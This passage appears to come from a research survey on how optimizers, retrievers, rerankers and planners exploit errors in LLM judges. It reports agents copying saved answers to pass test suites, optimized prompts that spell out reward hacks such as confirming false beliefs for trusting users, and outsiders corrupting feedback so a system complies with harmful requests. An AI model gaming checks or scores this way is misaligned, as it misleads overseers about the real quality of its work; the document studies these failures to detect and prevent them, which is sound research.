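3. The controlling agent applies the edit, reruns the tests and restores the old prompt if the pass rate has fallen.

The teacher can't overrule the program. This ordering also saves compute, because the program needs almost none to run. In the one run where Wahi counted tokens, the critic, optimizer and teacher together used about 15,000, while testing the agent used about 45 million.

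Suites with at least 20 cases also include a frozen held-out set. The models that diagnose failures and write edits are never shown these cases, and the controlling agent receives only the overall pass rate. On the largest suite, with 100 cases, one round of optimization raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers such similar gains unlikely to be a coincidence. However, the held-out gain amounts to only two cases, so it is weak evidence that the improvement carries over to other cases.

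The last safeguard is a planted case that an agent can pass only by cheating. Wahi got the idea by accident, from a contract case that required the agent to report a full stop in a standard introduction as a serious violation, which no sensible reading would produce. The agents that had copied saved answers passed it, which exposed them. Wahi now adds such cases on purpose, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. An agent could avoid detection by copying only some answers and failing the planted case, but Wahi has not seen this happen.

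In about 50 rounds of revision across the ten suites, the study counts 13 rejections or reversals:

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| The score fell after the edit | 6 |
| The edit told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The edit added too many examples | 2 |
| The edit replaced the rubric with a placeholder | 1 |
| An agent passed a planted case | 1 |

Wahi presents all 13 as harmful changes that the safeguards stopped, but that seems overstated. The two edits with too many examples had followed the optimizer's instructions, which allowed three, while the program allowed only one. According to the study, the loop had promoted the placeholder edit described earlier before a person noticed.

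The teacher approved all six edits that lowered scores, including one that cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. It reads each edit without seeing what the edit does. It also explains its objections and gives the optimizer up to three attempts, so an edit approved on the third attempt may be better than the earlier ones or may only satisfy the teacher's objections.

None of the 13 entries involves an edit that exploited a judge's preference, and most of the safeguards would probably miss one. The boilerplate broke no formal rule and raised the score, and it would have done the same on held-out cases, since the same judge would grade them. Planted cases can catch stolen answers but not persuasive wording. The teacher might have flagged it, but it can make the same kinds of mistakes as the judge. The agent's precision, which did not depend on the judge's opinion of the explanations,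 shows that the higher score reflected no real improvement.

Repeating the tests does not solve this problem either. *PROTEA* (2026), a tool for revising the prompts in systems with several LLM steps, rejects edits that copy test questions. When it runs automatically, it keeps an edit only if repeated checks show an improvement. The repeated checks protect against lucky results, but not against a judge that consistently gives higher scores to certain words.

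Wahi also tried to improve the code-quality judge by rewriting its rubric. Four rounds of changes, including tighter definitions and score caps for known defects, failed to raise its exact agreement with the reference ratings above the original 46.3%. In the next round, Wahi left the rubric alone but made the judge write its reasons before its score instead of after. Agreement rose to 51.9%, a small improvement from 25 to 28 matches on 54 code repositories. It also isn't clear how much of the improvement reflects better judgment, because people had rated only 15 of the repositories and a model had rated the rest.

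The whole study comes from one author using internal systems that others can't inspect. Most of the suites have fewer than 20 cases, each result comes from a single run, and every model belongs to the same family. The incidents are credible examples of what can go wrong, and the boilerplate edit is valuable because it arose in ordinary work. But they can't show how often prompt optimizers exploit judges, and Wahi warns against using them that way.

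### Controlled tests

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, tested GEPA in three settings where they had deliberately made the reward exploitable. In one, a model built chains of words such as ROCK, ROLL and DICE, in which each neighbouring pair belongs to a familiar phrase. The model then criticized its own chain for an LLM grader to read. Admitting that a link was weak could lead the grader to reject that link, so the model could get a higher reward by insisting that its work was correct.

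In another setting, the reward favoured agreeing with false beliefs when a user seemed trusting. One optimized prompt instructed the model to review its record of the user's past behaviour, debunk the belief if the user tended to check facts, and confirm it if they tended to follow advice blindly. The third setting rewarded the model for following hints that pointed to wrong answers on multiple-choice questions.

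In all three settings, most of the prompts that caused frequent exploitation described the strategy in plain English. Models that had learned to exploit the reward at similar rates through reinforcement learning mentioned the strategy less consistently in their written reasoning. The researchers also had a language model delete the exploitative instructions, which reduced exploitation while generally preserving legitimate improvements.

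The deletions sometimes left fragments that still indirectly encouraged exploitation. A prompt may also omit an exploit that the model already uses without instruction. In an early version of the word game, the model often skipped the self-criticism from the start, so the prompt did not need an instruction to skip it. The researchers had to strengthen the original instructions before they could study the effect.

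This experiment shows that GEPA can find an exploit and write it down when researchers build a setting that rewards exploitation. A test of ordinary use would run GEPA with a typical judge and a reward not designed to be exploitable, then compare the judge's scores with blind human ratings.

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, studied a setup closer to ordinary use, although the loop revised programs instead of prompts. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs per round for twelve rounds, and the best two from each round were the starting point for the next. Half of each program's score came from tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8, judging in a widely used evaluation tool with its recommended settings. A separate set of tests, which did not affect the score, measured whether the programs were correct.

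One task was to merge overlapping or touching ranges of numbers. In two runs of 96 programs each, 90 and 93 programs scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed the separate tests. The winning program wrongly merged the range from 1 to 2 with the range from 3 to 4. The judge's explanation described what the faulty line did and gave it as a reason for a perfect score. When Gozel asked the judge to write the program itself, it succeeded only once in three attempts and made similar mistakes.

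The error was already common in the first round, so the loop did not have to search for it. The loop kept choosing programs with the error because the judge made the same mistake and the tests that counted towards the score had no case that would reveal it. On another task, 37 programs in one run and 41 in the other scored well despite being wrong, but both runs ended with correct programs. On the remaining two tasks, the model wrote correct programs from the start, so the problem did not arise. Four small programming tasks can't establish how common the problem is, but they show that a recent, capable judge can support a wrong answer round after round.

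### When an outsider corrupts the feedback

In all the cases so far, the developers controlled the score. *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when an outsider interferes with the score. This could happen, for example, when a company gets its scores from another company's service or optimizes its prompts on customer messages that its staff can't read for privacy reasons. The outsider in this study had no access to the model's weights or the optimizer's code.

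Manipulated feedback did much more damage than harmful requests alone. With the usual helpfulness score, training on harmful requests made the system slightly safer, because the optimizer added instructions to refuse them. When the feedback rewarded harmful answers, the optimizer wrote prompts that made the system much more likely to comply, even though the stated goal was still to be helpful. False feedback hidden inside users' messages also weakened the system, and planting it required no access to the real scores.

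The choice of score mattered even without interference. When the researchers replaced the helpfulness score with one for correctness, training on the same harmful requests made the system less safe. This could happen without any judge error because the correctness score left out safety, which the developers cared about.

Marking which parts of the input might contain false feedback greatly reduced the effect of the messages with hidden feedback without making the system less helpful. The researchers ran each experiment only once, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. The defence only helps the optimizer tell real feedback from fake, so it would not have stopped the boilerplate edit in Wahi's study, where the feedback was real but the judge was wrong.

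## Retrievers and rerankers graded by relevance judges

A *retriever* affects the answer by picking the documents that the downstream model reads, not by writing text as query writers and prompt writers do. It can therefore exploit a judge's errors only by picking documents that the judge overrates.

Many search systems work in two steps. A retriever quickly narrows a large collection to perhaps a hundred documents, and a slower *reranker* puts those in order. A *dense retriever* turns the query and each document into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and ranks documents by how similar their embeddings are to the query's. An older method, BM25, matches words and is not trained on relevance labels.

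A *relevance judge* grades how well a document fits a query, a job that people used to do. UMBRELA, a widely used judge, is an open-source version of a method Microsoft developed for Bing. It prompts GPT-4o to grade each query-document pair from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). Researchers usually compare such grades with human grades from TREC, a series of public evaluations of search systems.

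A relevance judge's errors can enter a search system by three routes:

- The judge labels documents in advance, and the labels become training data.
- The judge scores the documents that the model picks during training, and the score is the reward.
- The judge itself does the reranking, with no training at all.

### How a labelling error becomes a preference

Developers usually train dense retrievers with a *contrastive* loss, which raises the score of a document labelled relevant and lowers the scores of others. A common version is InfoNCE, which Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-GRPO*, used in the first stage of training a retriever for the shopping site Taobao:

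loss = −ln [exp(s(q, d⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(s(q, d)/τ)].

Here s is the similarity between the query q and a document, d⁺ is the document labelled relevant, and the sum covers d⁺ and the documents treated as irrelevant. The temperature τ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity.

An LLM judge may overrate pages that repeat the query's words. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) describes earlier tests in which researchers inserted query words at random positions in irrelevant documents, and most LLMs sometimes graded those documents as relevant.

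Now take pairs of equally useful documents, where only one repeats the query's words. In 80% of the pairs, the judge labels the repetitive document as the relevant one. If the retriever can add a fixed bonus b to the score of repetitive documents, and τ is 1, the average loss is

0.8 × ln(1 + e⁻ᵇ) + 0.2 × ln(1 + eᵇ).

This is smallest when b = ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. The trained retriever then ranks a repetitive page above a better one unless the better page leads by more than 1.39 on content. More labels from the same judge would only bring b closer to 1.39. If the judge made as many mistakes but favoured each page equally often, the best bonus would be ln(0.5/0.5), which is zero.

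### A marker planted in the training documents

Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026) tested this mechanism directly in *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*. They took 1,000 queries, each with a relevant document, and about 200,000 unlabelled documents similar in topic and length. They added the string "[X]" to the start of a fraction M of the relevant documents and a fraction 1 − M of the unlabelled ones, and trained two small retrievers on this data.

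By the calculation above, the marker's best bonus is ln(0.9²/0.1²), or about 4.4, when M is 0.9. The bonus is zero when M is 0.5, since the marker then carries no information.

In the test, exactly half of the relevant documents had the marker, so it did not indicate relevance. Retrievers trained with M at 0.9 or 1.0 were still worse at finding relevant documents without the marker than those with it. Retrievers trained with M at 0.5 were not, and neither was BM25.

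The researchers then looked for similar effects in three leading retrievers. They trained a simple classifier to predict from a document's embedding, without any query, whether annotators were likely to have labelled it relevant. On most datasets, the retrievers found relevant documents more easily when the classifier scored those documents highly. To rule out other explanations, the researchers matched high-scoring and low-scoring Wikipedia paragraphs on features such as length. The gap remained large for the three retrievers but was considerably smaller for BM25.

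The favoured documents tended to be self-contained summaries of mainstream topics, while annotators had often left niche or highly technical material unlabelled. Any labelling process with consistent biases can have this effect, even without an LLM judge. An LLM judge could make it worse by applying the same biases to far more documents.

### Preference for machine-written text

Some retrievers rank text written by an LLM above human text with the same meaning. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, traced when this starts. They mixed human-written passages with versions rewritten by Llama 2, and calculated a retriever's preference as

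100 × (human score − LLM score) / (human score + LLM score).

The table shows results for one retriever, Contriever, on two datasets, based only on the top-ranked passage. A positive number means the retriever favours human text.

| Contriever's training | SciFact | NQ320K |
|---|---|---|
| No relevance labels | +19.9 | +17.7 |
| MS MARCO | −25.5 | −22.6 |
| The test dataset's human-written version | −16.5 | +96.4 |
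| The test dataset's LLM-written version | −57.1 | −49.7 |

MS MARCO, a large set of labelled passages, predates modern AI writing tools, yet training on it reversed Contriever's preference. Xion and Nejdl conclude that MS MARCO consistently pushes retrievers towards LLM text, but across four retrievers and two datasets, the preference moved that way in only five of eight cases. The three retrievers they trained on MS MARCO themselves also became worse at finding the right passage in either version, so changes in these retrievers' preferences are hard to interpret.

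Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) provide stronger support in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*. They trained three retrievers on MS MARCO and tested them on 14 datasets. The preference moved towards LLM text in 34 of the 42 combinations of retriever and dataset.

In all eight cases, a retriever trained on the LLM-written version of a dataset favoured LLM text more than one trained on the human version did. The simple bonus calculation may not explain this, because the irrelevant passages in that training data were presumably LLM-written too. The retrievers may just have become better at matching queries to the kind of text they trained on.

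It isn't clear which feature of LLM text the retrievers respond to. Huang and colleagues suggest perplexity, since both LLM text and passages labelled relevant tend to be more predictable. But perplexity correlated very weakly with retrieval scores (−0.033 to −0.021). Xion and Nejdl measured perplexity with the retrievers' own encoders and found that the more predictable version of a passage got the higher score about half the time or less.

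A judge may not share this preference for LLM text. Balog and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the passages from 4,000 query-passage pairs, and Gemini 1.5 Pro graded the rewrites slightly lower overall than the originals. A retriever trained on such a judge's labels could still learn to favour LLM text, just as it can when trained on human labels for human text.

### When the judge is also the reranker

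A search system can also use the judge directly, by sorting documents by its grades. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, simulated what happens when the same judge then evaluates the result. They took the 60 best retrieval systems submitted to a 2024 TREC evaluation, reordered each system's documents by UMBRELA's grades, and scored the new rankings with both UMBRELA's and human grades.

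The score was NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain), which was also the reward for the query rewriter in SAGE. In its simplest form, NDCG divides the grade of the document at each rank i by log₂(i + 1) and adds up the results. It then divides this total by the highest total any order could achieve, which gives a number between 0 and 1. If the only three graded documents, from first to third, have grades 3, 0 and 1, the total is 3 + 0 + 0.5 = 3.5. The best order, 3, 1, 0, gives 3.63, so the NDCG is 0.96.

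After the reranking, twelve systems scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's grades, which is almost perfect. With human grades, they scored between 0.68 and 0.72.

The design almost guarantees high scores, because the same UMBRELA grades were used to rank the documents and to score the ranking. A system could lose points only by failing to retrieve documents that UMBRELA graded highly. Part of the gap may also come from UMBRELA's general leniency. One of the original systems, which already contained an LLM evaluator, scored 0.81 with UMBRELA's grades and 0.63 with human grades.

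The order of the systems is therefore more informative than the size of the scores. UMBRELA and the human assessors disagreed about which of two systems was better in 8% of pairs before reranking and 18% afterwards. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, fell from 0.84 to 0.63. Among the top 20 systems, which researchers most need to tell apart, it was only 0.44, equivalent to disagreement on about 28% of pairs.

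Reranking with UMBRELA also improved the systems according to the human grades. A judge can therefore be useful as a component, even though its scores then become a poor measure of how much it helped. Balog and colleagues mention an example of this problem from a real competition, a system built specifically for the TREC evaluation that UMBRELA ranked 5th and human assessors ranked 28th.

### Judges that favour similar rankers

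The reranker and the judge don't have to be the same model for this to happen. Balog and colleagues used four Gemini models to judge rerankers built on several LLMs, including Google's older T5 family and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was also one of the judges. For comparison, they created artificial rankings by sorting documents according to human grades, then damaged some of them by swapping good results with bad ones. These are some of the NDCG scores for the first ten results on the 2019 queries:

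| Ranking | Human grades | Gemini 1.5 Pro's grades |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.712 |
| Reranked by RankT5 | 0.731 | 0.916 |
| Reranked by Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Sorted by human grades, two good results swapped with bad ones | 0.739 | 0.771 |
| Sorted by human grades | 0.892 | 0.864 |

RankT5 was about as good as the damaged ranking according to the human grades, but Gemini 1.5 Pro scored RankT5 0.145 higher and placed it above the undamaged ranking.

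Balog and colleagues call this a clear bias towards LLM-based rankers. However, their comparison is itself circular, because the same human grades were used to create the artificial rankings and to score them. A second group of human assessors would disagree with some of those grades, so they would probably give the artificial rankings lower scores too. Without such a group, it's hard to say how much of the reversal comes from the judge's bias.

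*Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) used eight rerankers from three families as judges and had each one evaluate BM25 and all eight rerankers, including itself. Each judge tended to rank itself first and its own family next. The monoT5 and RankLLaMA families also rated each other well above the third family, Rank1, whose models write out their reasoning before giving a judgment.

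Incomplete human grades could explain some of the disagreement about Rank1. Human assessors had graded only 71% to 88% of its top ten documents, so its human-based scores are probably too low. They had graded at least 95% of RankLLaMA's top ten, so missing grades can't explain much of that family's preference for itself.

The same judges matched or beat UMBRELA on a standard check, agreement with human assessors, in about 40% of comparisons. A developer who relied on that check alone could approve a judge that puts its own rankings first.

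### Dietz's argument

In the essay *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, Laura Dietz of the University of New Hampshire argues that an LLM judge's success makes it less useful for evaluation. Researchers show that the judge agrees with people about existing systems, and developers then build it into new systems because it improves them. But the researchers tested the judge on systems that did not contain it, so their results are weak evidence of how well it grades the new ones. The leaderboard starts to reward similarity to the judge, and nobody notices because scores keep rising.

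Dietz doesn't think the usual safeguards solve this. Evaluators can combine several judges, vary the prompts or use models from different companies, but developers can build any of these into their systems too. Results from Balog, Meng and their colleagues suggest that even a secret judge offers limited protection, since different models often make similar judgments. Dietz argues that human judgment is the only signal developers can't build in as a reusable component.

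Human labels protect a test mainly when they are new, because developers can't have trained on them yet. Developers routinely train rerankers on old labels, and a model can overfit to the habits of one group of assessors.

Dietz proposes to keep using LLM judges but check them in every evaluation cycle against fresh human grades of the current systems. This seems practical, since Microsoft already compares its LLM labels regularly with those of trained assessors. In experiments that Dietz and colleagues cite, people shown an LLM's answer tended to agree with it even when it was wrong, so the assessors should grade without seeing the judge's answer. The check should also report agreement on the top systems separately, because it was weakest there in the UMBRELA simulation.

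Regular checks work better for a yearly competition than for a training run, which may call the judge many thousands of times before anyone collects new grades.

### Training on a live judge's reward

None of the results so far shows a search model learning to exploit a judge's errors through optimization. A retriever trained on fixed labels can inherit only the errors already in them, and a judge used as a reranker doesn't learn. A live judge also grades the new documents that the retriever returns as it changes during training, so the retriever can be rewarded for the judge's mistake about a page that nobody had labelled.

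One published retriever, Taobao's, combines this kind of training with a gold measure. Liu, Wen and colleagues trained it with GRPO after the contrastive stage. A 42-billion-parameter language model, TaoSR1, scored how relevant each retrieved product was to the query. The reward also included the product's quality, based on past sales and customer satisfaction, and a bonus for products that ordinary keyword search would miss.

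The researchers added that bonus to avoid duplicating the results of keyword search. It may also have made the retriever less likely to favour repetitive descriptions, because a product earns less of the bonus when its description shares many words with the query.

One of Liu, Wen and colleagues' offline measures, the share of good products among the first 100, is circular because it depends on a relevance model's judgments. But in a live test, people labelled the top ten products for 2,000 queries. The team reports that its online experiments supported the new retriever, and Taobao has deployed it. This is reassuring about the finished system, but comparing two finished systems can't show whether TaoSR1's scores rose faster than human ratings during training.

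In *On-Policy Distillation Meets Off-Policy GRPO*, Prabhakar, Pan and Ankisettipalli (2026) trained a reranker in a similar way at the software company SAP. The model sampled eight orderings of each set of documents, and an LLM judge scored them. The judge had agreed with human labels on 174 of 188 examples, and it mostly erred by rejecting relevant documents. The table gives NDCG for the first six results, based on the benchmarks' own labels.

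| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out queries from the training datasets | 0.722 | 0.742 |
| Eleven other datasets | 0.694 | 0.688 |

The gain did not carry over to the other datasets, where the drop was well within the margin of error. On LitSearch, one of these datasets, the trained reranker scored only 0.125, while a smaller untrained model scored 0.982. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that training made the reranker too specialized. However, they don't report its LitSearch score before training, and its average over the eleven datasets hardly changed, so it may already have been weak on LitSearch.

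The reranker also seems to have learned something useful from the judge's rewards. A smaller model trained with it as the teacher scored 0.767 on the eleven datasets, compared with 0.741 when the same procedure used the original reranker. It doesn't look as if the reranker badly exploited the judge, though most of these comparisons come from single runs.

Reinforcement learning also works for retrievers without a live judge. In *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026), Liu, Liang and colleagues calculated rewards from fixed LLM rankings of up to 20 documents for each of 4,963 queries. On BRIGHT, a benchmark of difficult searches, their retrievers beat ones trained on the same data with two standard losses. The retrievers could still learn any errors in the LLM's rankings, but training could not reward them for finding new ones.

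No one seems to have tracked both a live judge's reward and fresh human grades while a retriever trained. That would be the most direct test of exploitation, and it would require people to grade the documents retrieved at several points during training.

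## Planners rewarded by judges

A *planner* splits a task into steps, chooses a tool for each one and hands the steps to an *executor*, the model or program that carries them out.

Judges reward planners in two main ways. Some compare the system's final answer with a known correct one, so a plan earns a reward only if it leads to an answer the judge accepts. Others rate the plan itself, so a persuasive plan can score well even if it doesn't help the executor.

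### AgentFlow's shared reward

Li and colleagues took the first approach in AgentFlow. The system has four modules that share a memory, and it works in turns:

1. The planner reads the question and the memory, sets a sub-goal and picks a tool.
2. The executor runs the tool.
3. The verifier decides whether the result is valid and whether the memory now holds enough to answer the question.
4. If it doesn't, the result goes into the memory and a new turn begins. If it does, the generator writes the final answer.

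All four modules were copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and training changed only the planner. Its tools were two kinds of search, a web page reader, a Python coder and a plain language model. The training questions came from search and mathematics datasets with known answers. The system attempted each question eight times, with at most three turns per attempt.

GPT-4o compared each final answer with the known one and returned true or false. Every planning turn in the attempt then received the same reward, 1 or 0. The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks with different planners and the other modules unchanged.

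| Planner | Average accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 38.5% | – |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 44.3% | +5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to imitate GPT-4o's plans | 19.5% | −19.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the judge's verdicts | 55.7% | +17.2 |

The appendix shows that GPT-4o was also the judge in the evaluation, apparently with the same instructions. The main results include no second judge or human ratings, so they don't test for exploitation. If training had taught the planner to produce answers that GPT-4o wrongly accepts, those mistakes would also have raised the reported accuracy.

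Much of the gain is probably real, though. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 16.7% to 40.0%. Its answers are whole numbers, which leaves little room for lenient grading. However, the competition has only 30 problems, so the rise amounts to about seven more correct answers.

Another benchmark, Game of 24, is easier to misjudge. The system has to combine four numbers, using each once, to make 24. The judge is instructed to treat mathematically identical answers as equivalent, but any expression that equals 24 has the same value as the reference solution. Given the numbers 1, 1, 6 and 9, the untrained system once answered (6 × 9) − ((1 + 1) × 15), which equals 24 but uses 15, which was not one of the given numbers. Li and colleagues list this as a failure, but a judge that followed the instructions literally could accept it. A short program could check which numbers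 an answer uses. Such mistakes could distort the measured gain, from 31% to 53%, but not the training, because Game of 24 was not part of the training data.

### How one wrong verdict spreads

Suppose two of the eight attempts at a question are correct, and the judge accepts both of them and one wrong answer. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.518, so every turn in the three accepted attempts gets an advantage of 1.21. If the judge had rejected the wrong answer, the turns in that attempt would have got −0.54, and the turns in the two correct attempts would have got 1.62. The judge's mistake makes the decisions that led to the wrong answer more likely and weakens the reward for good ones.

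The training objective averages over the turns in each attempt, so a wrongly accepted attempt doesn't do more damage when it has more turns. A three-turn attempt has the same total weight as a one-turn attempt, with a third of that weight on each turn.

Sharing the reward across all turns also gives useless turns credit when the judge is right. In one evaluation example, the trained planner solved a Game of 24 puzzle in six turns. The first three failed, the fourth found the answer by trying combinations systematically, the fifth tested a wrong formula that gave 108, and the sixth looked the puzzle up on Google. If this had been a training attempt, all six turns would have earned the same reward. Useless turns should also appear in failed attempts, so their average advantage over many questions should be small.

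A planner, like a prompt rewriter, can exploit the judge's mistakes only if some of the planner's outputs trigger them more often than others. For instance, if the judge tended to accept answers that name several candidates, the planner could learn to run searches that return several candidates.

GPT-4o sometimes accepted empty responses in tests by Zhao and colleagues. Judge errors are harder for AgentFlow's planner to exploit, though not impossible, because the planner doesn't write the final answer and the judge is instructed to ignore the reasoning and look only at that answer.

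### Rating the plan and measuring its benefit

A correct final answer doesn't prove that the plan was good, since a capable executor may succeed despite a bad one. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, therefore combined a rating of the plan with a measurement of how much it helped. In their system, TraceLift, the planner writes out its reasoning about a programming or mathematics problem, and a frozen executor uses it to write the program or answer. The reward is

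0.5 × V + 0.5 × Q × u.

V is 1 if the executor's result passes an automatic check and 0 if it doesn't. Q is a 0-to-1 rating of the plan's reasoning. The last term, u, is the executor's success rate with the plan minus its success rate without it. The main experiments used three attempts to estimate each rate.

These invented plans show how the parts interact:

| Plan | V | Q | u | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
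| Well rated and helpful | 1 | 0.9 | +0.67 | 0.80 |
| Well rated, makes no difference | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Well rated and harmful | 0 | 0.9 | −0.67 | −0.30 |
| Badly rated and harmful | 0 | 0.3 | −0.67 | −0.10 |

A good rating raises the reward only if the plan helps. If the plan does harm, a good rating increases the penalty, so, oddly, a harmful plan that reads badly gets a higher reward than one that reads well.

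A model trained to rate plans gave the rating. Han and colleagues collected 6,000 problems with sound reasoning and had a language model insert small flaws, such as a missed special case or a wrong operation. Another language model graded all the versions against a rubric, and the rating model learned from those grades. On held-out mathematics problems, it rated the sound version above a flawed one 99% of the time. The same process produced the flaws in the test and the training data, so this result is weak evidence of how well the model rates other kinds of bad plan.

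### Replacing the trained rater with a prompted judge

Han and colleagues then changed the reward and retrained the same planner, Qwen2.5-7B, on programming problems. Automatic tests checked the programs, so the judge's scores could not affect these results.

| Reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No training | 50.49% |
| Automatic check only (V) | 52.28% |
| Check plus rating, without the measured benefit (V and Q) | 51.55% |
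| Rating times benefit, without the check (Q × u) | 52.69% |
| Full reward | 54.89% |
| Full reward, with a prompted judge giving the rating | 51.54% |

The prompted judge was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the same rubric. Han and colleagues suggest that it gave too much credit to fluent plans that missed subtle constraints, but they offer this as an explanation and don't report measuring exploitation. They don't report that the judge's ratings rose during training, or that people found the highly rated plans worse than their ratings implied.

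The judge gave a perfect rating to 573 of 600 logged plans. A rating that is almost always 1 can't steer the planner towards better plans, and the reward becomes roughly 0.5 × V + 0.5 × u. If the ratings were this high from the start, the judge was uninformative. If they began lower and rose while the plans stayed just as flawed, the planner exploited the judge. Ratings from the first and last training steps would help to distinguish these two cases.

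The version without the measured benefit comes closest to rewarding a plan for how it reads. It scored 0.73 points lower than the automatic check alone, but that is only about nine of the roughly 1,228 test problems and could easily be chance. The full reward's lead over the prompted judge is more convincing, at about 41 problems, although Han and colleagues give no margin of error for these comparisons.

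One of their examples shows why a plan's text can mislead a reader. The task was to count the vowels in a word, counting "y" only when it was the last letter. The untrained planner left out the rule about "y". The planner trained on the check alone wrote a fuller plan that included the rule, but it also listed "y" among the ordinary vowels, so a program that followed the plan could count a final "y" twice. A judge looking for completeness might well prefer that plan to a shorter, correct one.

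Towards the end of training, TraceLift's plans averaged 136 tokens, compared with 166 for the planner trained on the check alone, so longer plans don't explain TraceLift's success.

### Whether executors follow well-rated plans

Rating a plan by its text also assumes that the executor will follow it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with three recent models and four benchmarks. Each model wrote a plan, which was then given to a general-purpose agent as context while it chose one action at a time.

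Agents carried out all the planned steps in order in 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. They followed longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, they followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of those with six or seven. These figures are rough because the program that matched actions to steps agreed only modestly with two human annotators (kappa of 0.31 and 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The annotators agreed with each other about as poorly, with a kappa of 0.35.

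The researchers also built executors that enforce particular kinds of plan. A predefined plan stays fixed, a sequential one changes after each step, a hierarchical one divides the task into sub-goals, and a search runs several candidate plans and keeps the most promising result. A judge, Gemma 4 26B, rated the plans from 0 to 3. These are the ALFWorld results for DeepSeek-V4:

| Use of the plan | Judge's rating | Tasks completed |
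|---|---|---|
| Context for a general-purpose agent | 2.84 | 48% |
| Sequential | 2.84 | 64% |
| Predefined | 2.75 | 55% |
| Hierarchical | 2.72 | 85% |
| Search | 2.53 | 91% |

The lowest-rated plans were associated with the highest task success, partly because the search executor gets several attempts at each task. The comparison within each row is fairer. For both models tested this way, the correlation between a plan's rating and the task's success was never stronger than 0.181, so the ratings explained at most about 3% of the variation in success.

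Most of the ratings were close to the maximum of 3, which alone weakens any correlation. Oota and colleagues also didn't train a planner on the ratings, so their results can't show exploitation. But the results suggest that a planner trained on such ratings could improve its score considerably without completing more tasks. The measured benefit in TraceLift's reward would help prevent this, because a plan that the executor ignores should bring no benefit on average.

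### Rating the tool calls

A judge can also evaluate the planner's actions. In *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers*, Li, Hu and Wang (2025) trained planners at WeChat that call a search tool and a code tool before a separate model writes the answer. In this system, RLTR, the judge decides whether the tool calls have gathered everything the answer needs. It doesn't need a known correct answer, which most of WeChat's questions lack.

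Most of the reward came from the judge's verdict, averaged over several samples. Rules subtracted points for repeated calls and errors, and gave −1 for an invalid format. The repetition penalty matters because making more calls is an obvious way to look thorough.

The training judge was Qwen3-30B-A3B, and a larger model from the same family, Qwen3-235B-A22B, graded the results. The table shows some of the results for the 8-billion-parameter planner, and its last column covers 855 public questions with known answers.

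| Training | Complete tool calls, normal questions | Complete tool calls, hard questions | Answers matching the known ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner before reinforcement learning | 67.2% | 46.4% | 44.4% |
| Planner rewarded for complete tool calls | 82.7% | 54.5% | 51.6% |
| Whole agent rewarded for its final answer | 69.6% | 44.4% | 45.2% |

The last column is the best evidence that the planner really improved, since the reward never involved known answers. A language model also checked the answers against the known ones, but that is easier than deciding whether a search was thorough. The gain in complete tool calls on normal questions was about twice as large. That difference could reflect some exploitation of the judge, or just the different questions.

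To check how reliable these judgments are, Li, Hu and Wang labelled 925 attempts by hand and compared the labels with verdicts from the larger Qwen model. The model's verdicts were right 74.6% of the time for tool calls and 65.3% for final answers. They conclude that rewards based on tool calls are more reliable.

But the judge's 74.6% accuracy is at most about five percentage points higher than it would have been if the judge had approved every attempt. The paper also reports an F1 score of 84.64%. F1 is usually 2A/(2A + E), where A is the number of correct approvals and E is the number of errors. With 235 errors, A must be about 647, which leaves only about 43 correct rejections. At least 647 of the 925 attempts, or about 70%, were therefore complete. The smaller model that gave the rewards wasn't included in this test and may be less accurate.

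None of these experiments shows a planner raising its judge's score without improving its results, but this could easily have gone unnoticed. AgentFlow used the same judge for training and evaluation. Han and colleagues don't report how the prompted judge's ratings changed, and RLTR's completeness scores and known answers come from different questions.

### Planners trained without a judge

Some planners avoid judge errors because they are trained on executors' results instead of judges' scores. In *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) rewarded their planner, EAGLET, when its plan helped a frozen executor get further with a task than it did without a plan. They made this comparison with a skilled and an unskilled version of the same model, and gave larger rewards to plans that led to shorter runs. They also used a rule to reward correct formatting.

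The plans raised the average score across three simulated environments from 39.5 to 59.4 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 84.5 to 88.1 for GPT-5. This reward also has weaknesses. If an executor already completes a task without help, no plan can improve the result, so the planner learns nothing from that executor. A lucky run can also make a useless plan look helpful, although luck should favour all plans about equally. The method works only in environments where success can be measured.

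*PersonalPlan* (Wen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) has no such measure. Its planner designs programming lessons for a team of AI tutors, based on a student's question and profile. The reward is entirely rule-based. A program checks that the steps can run in some order and that each tutor has the tools it needs. It also looks for words from the student's profile and for signs of four teaching phases, such as demonstrating a concept and having the student apply it.

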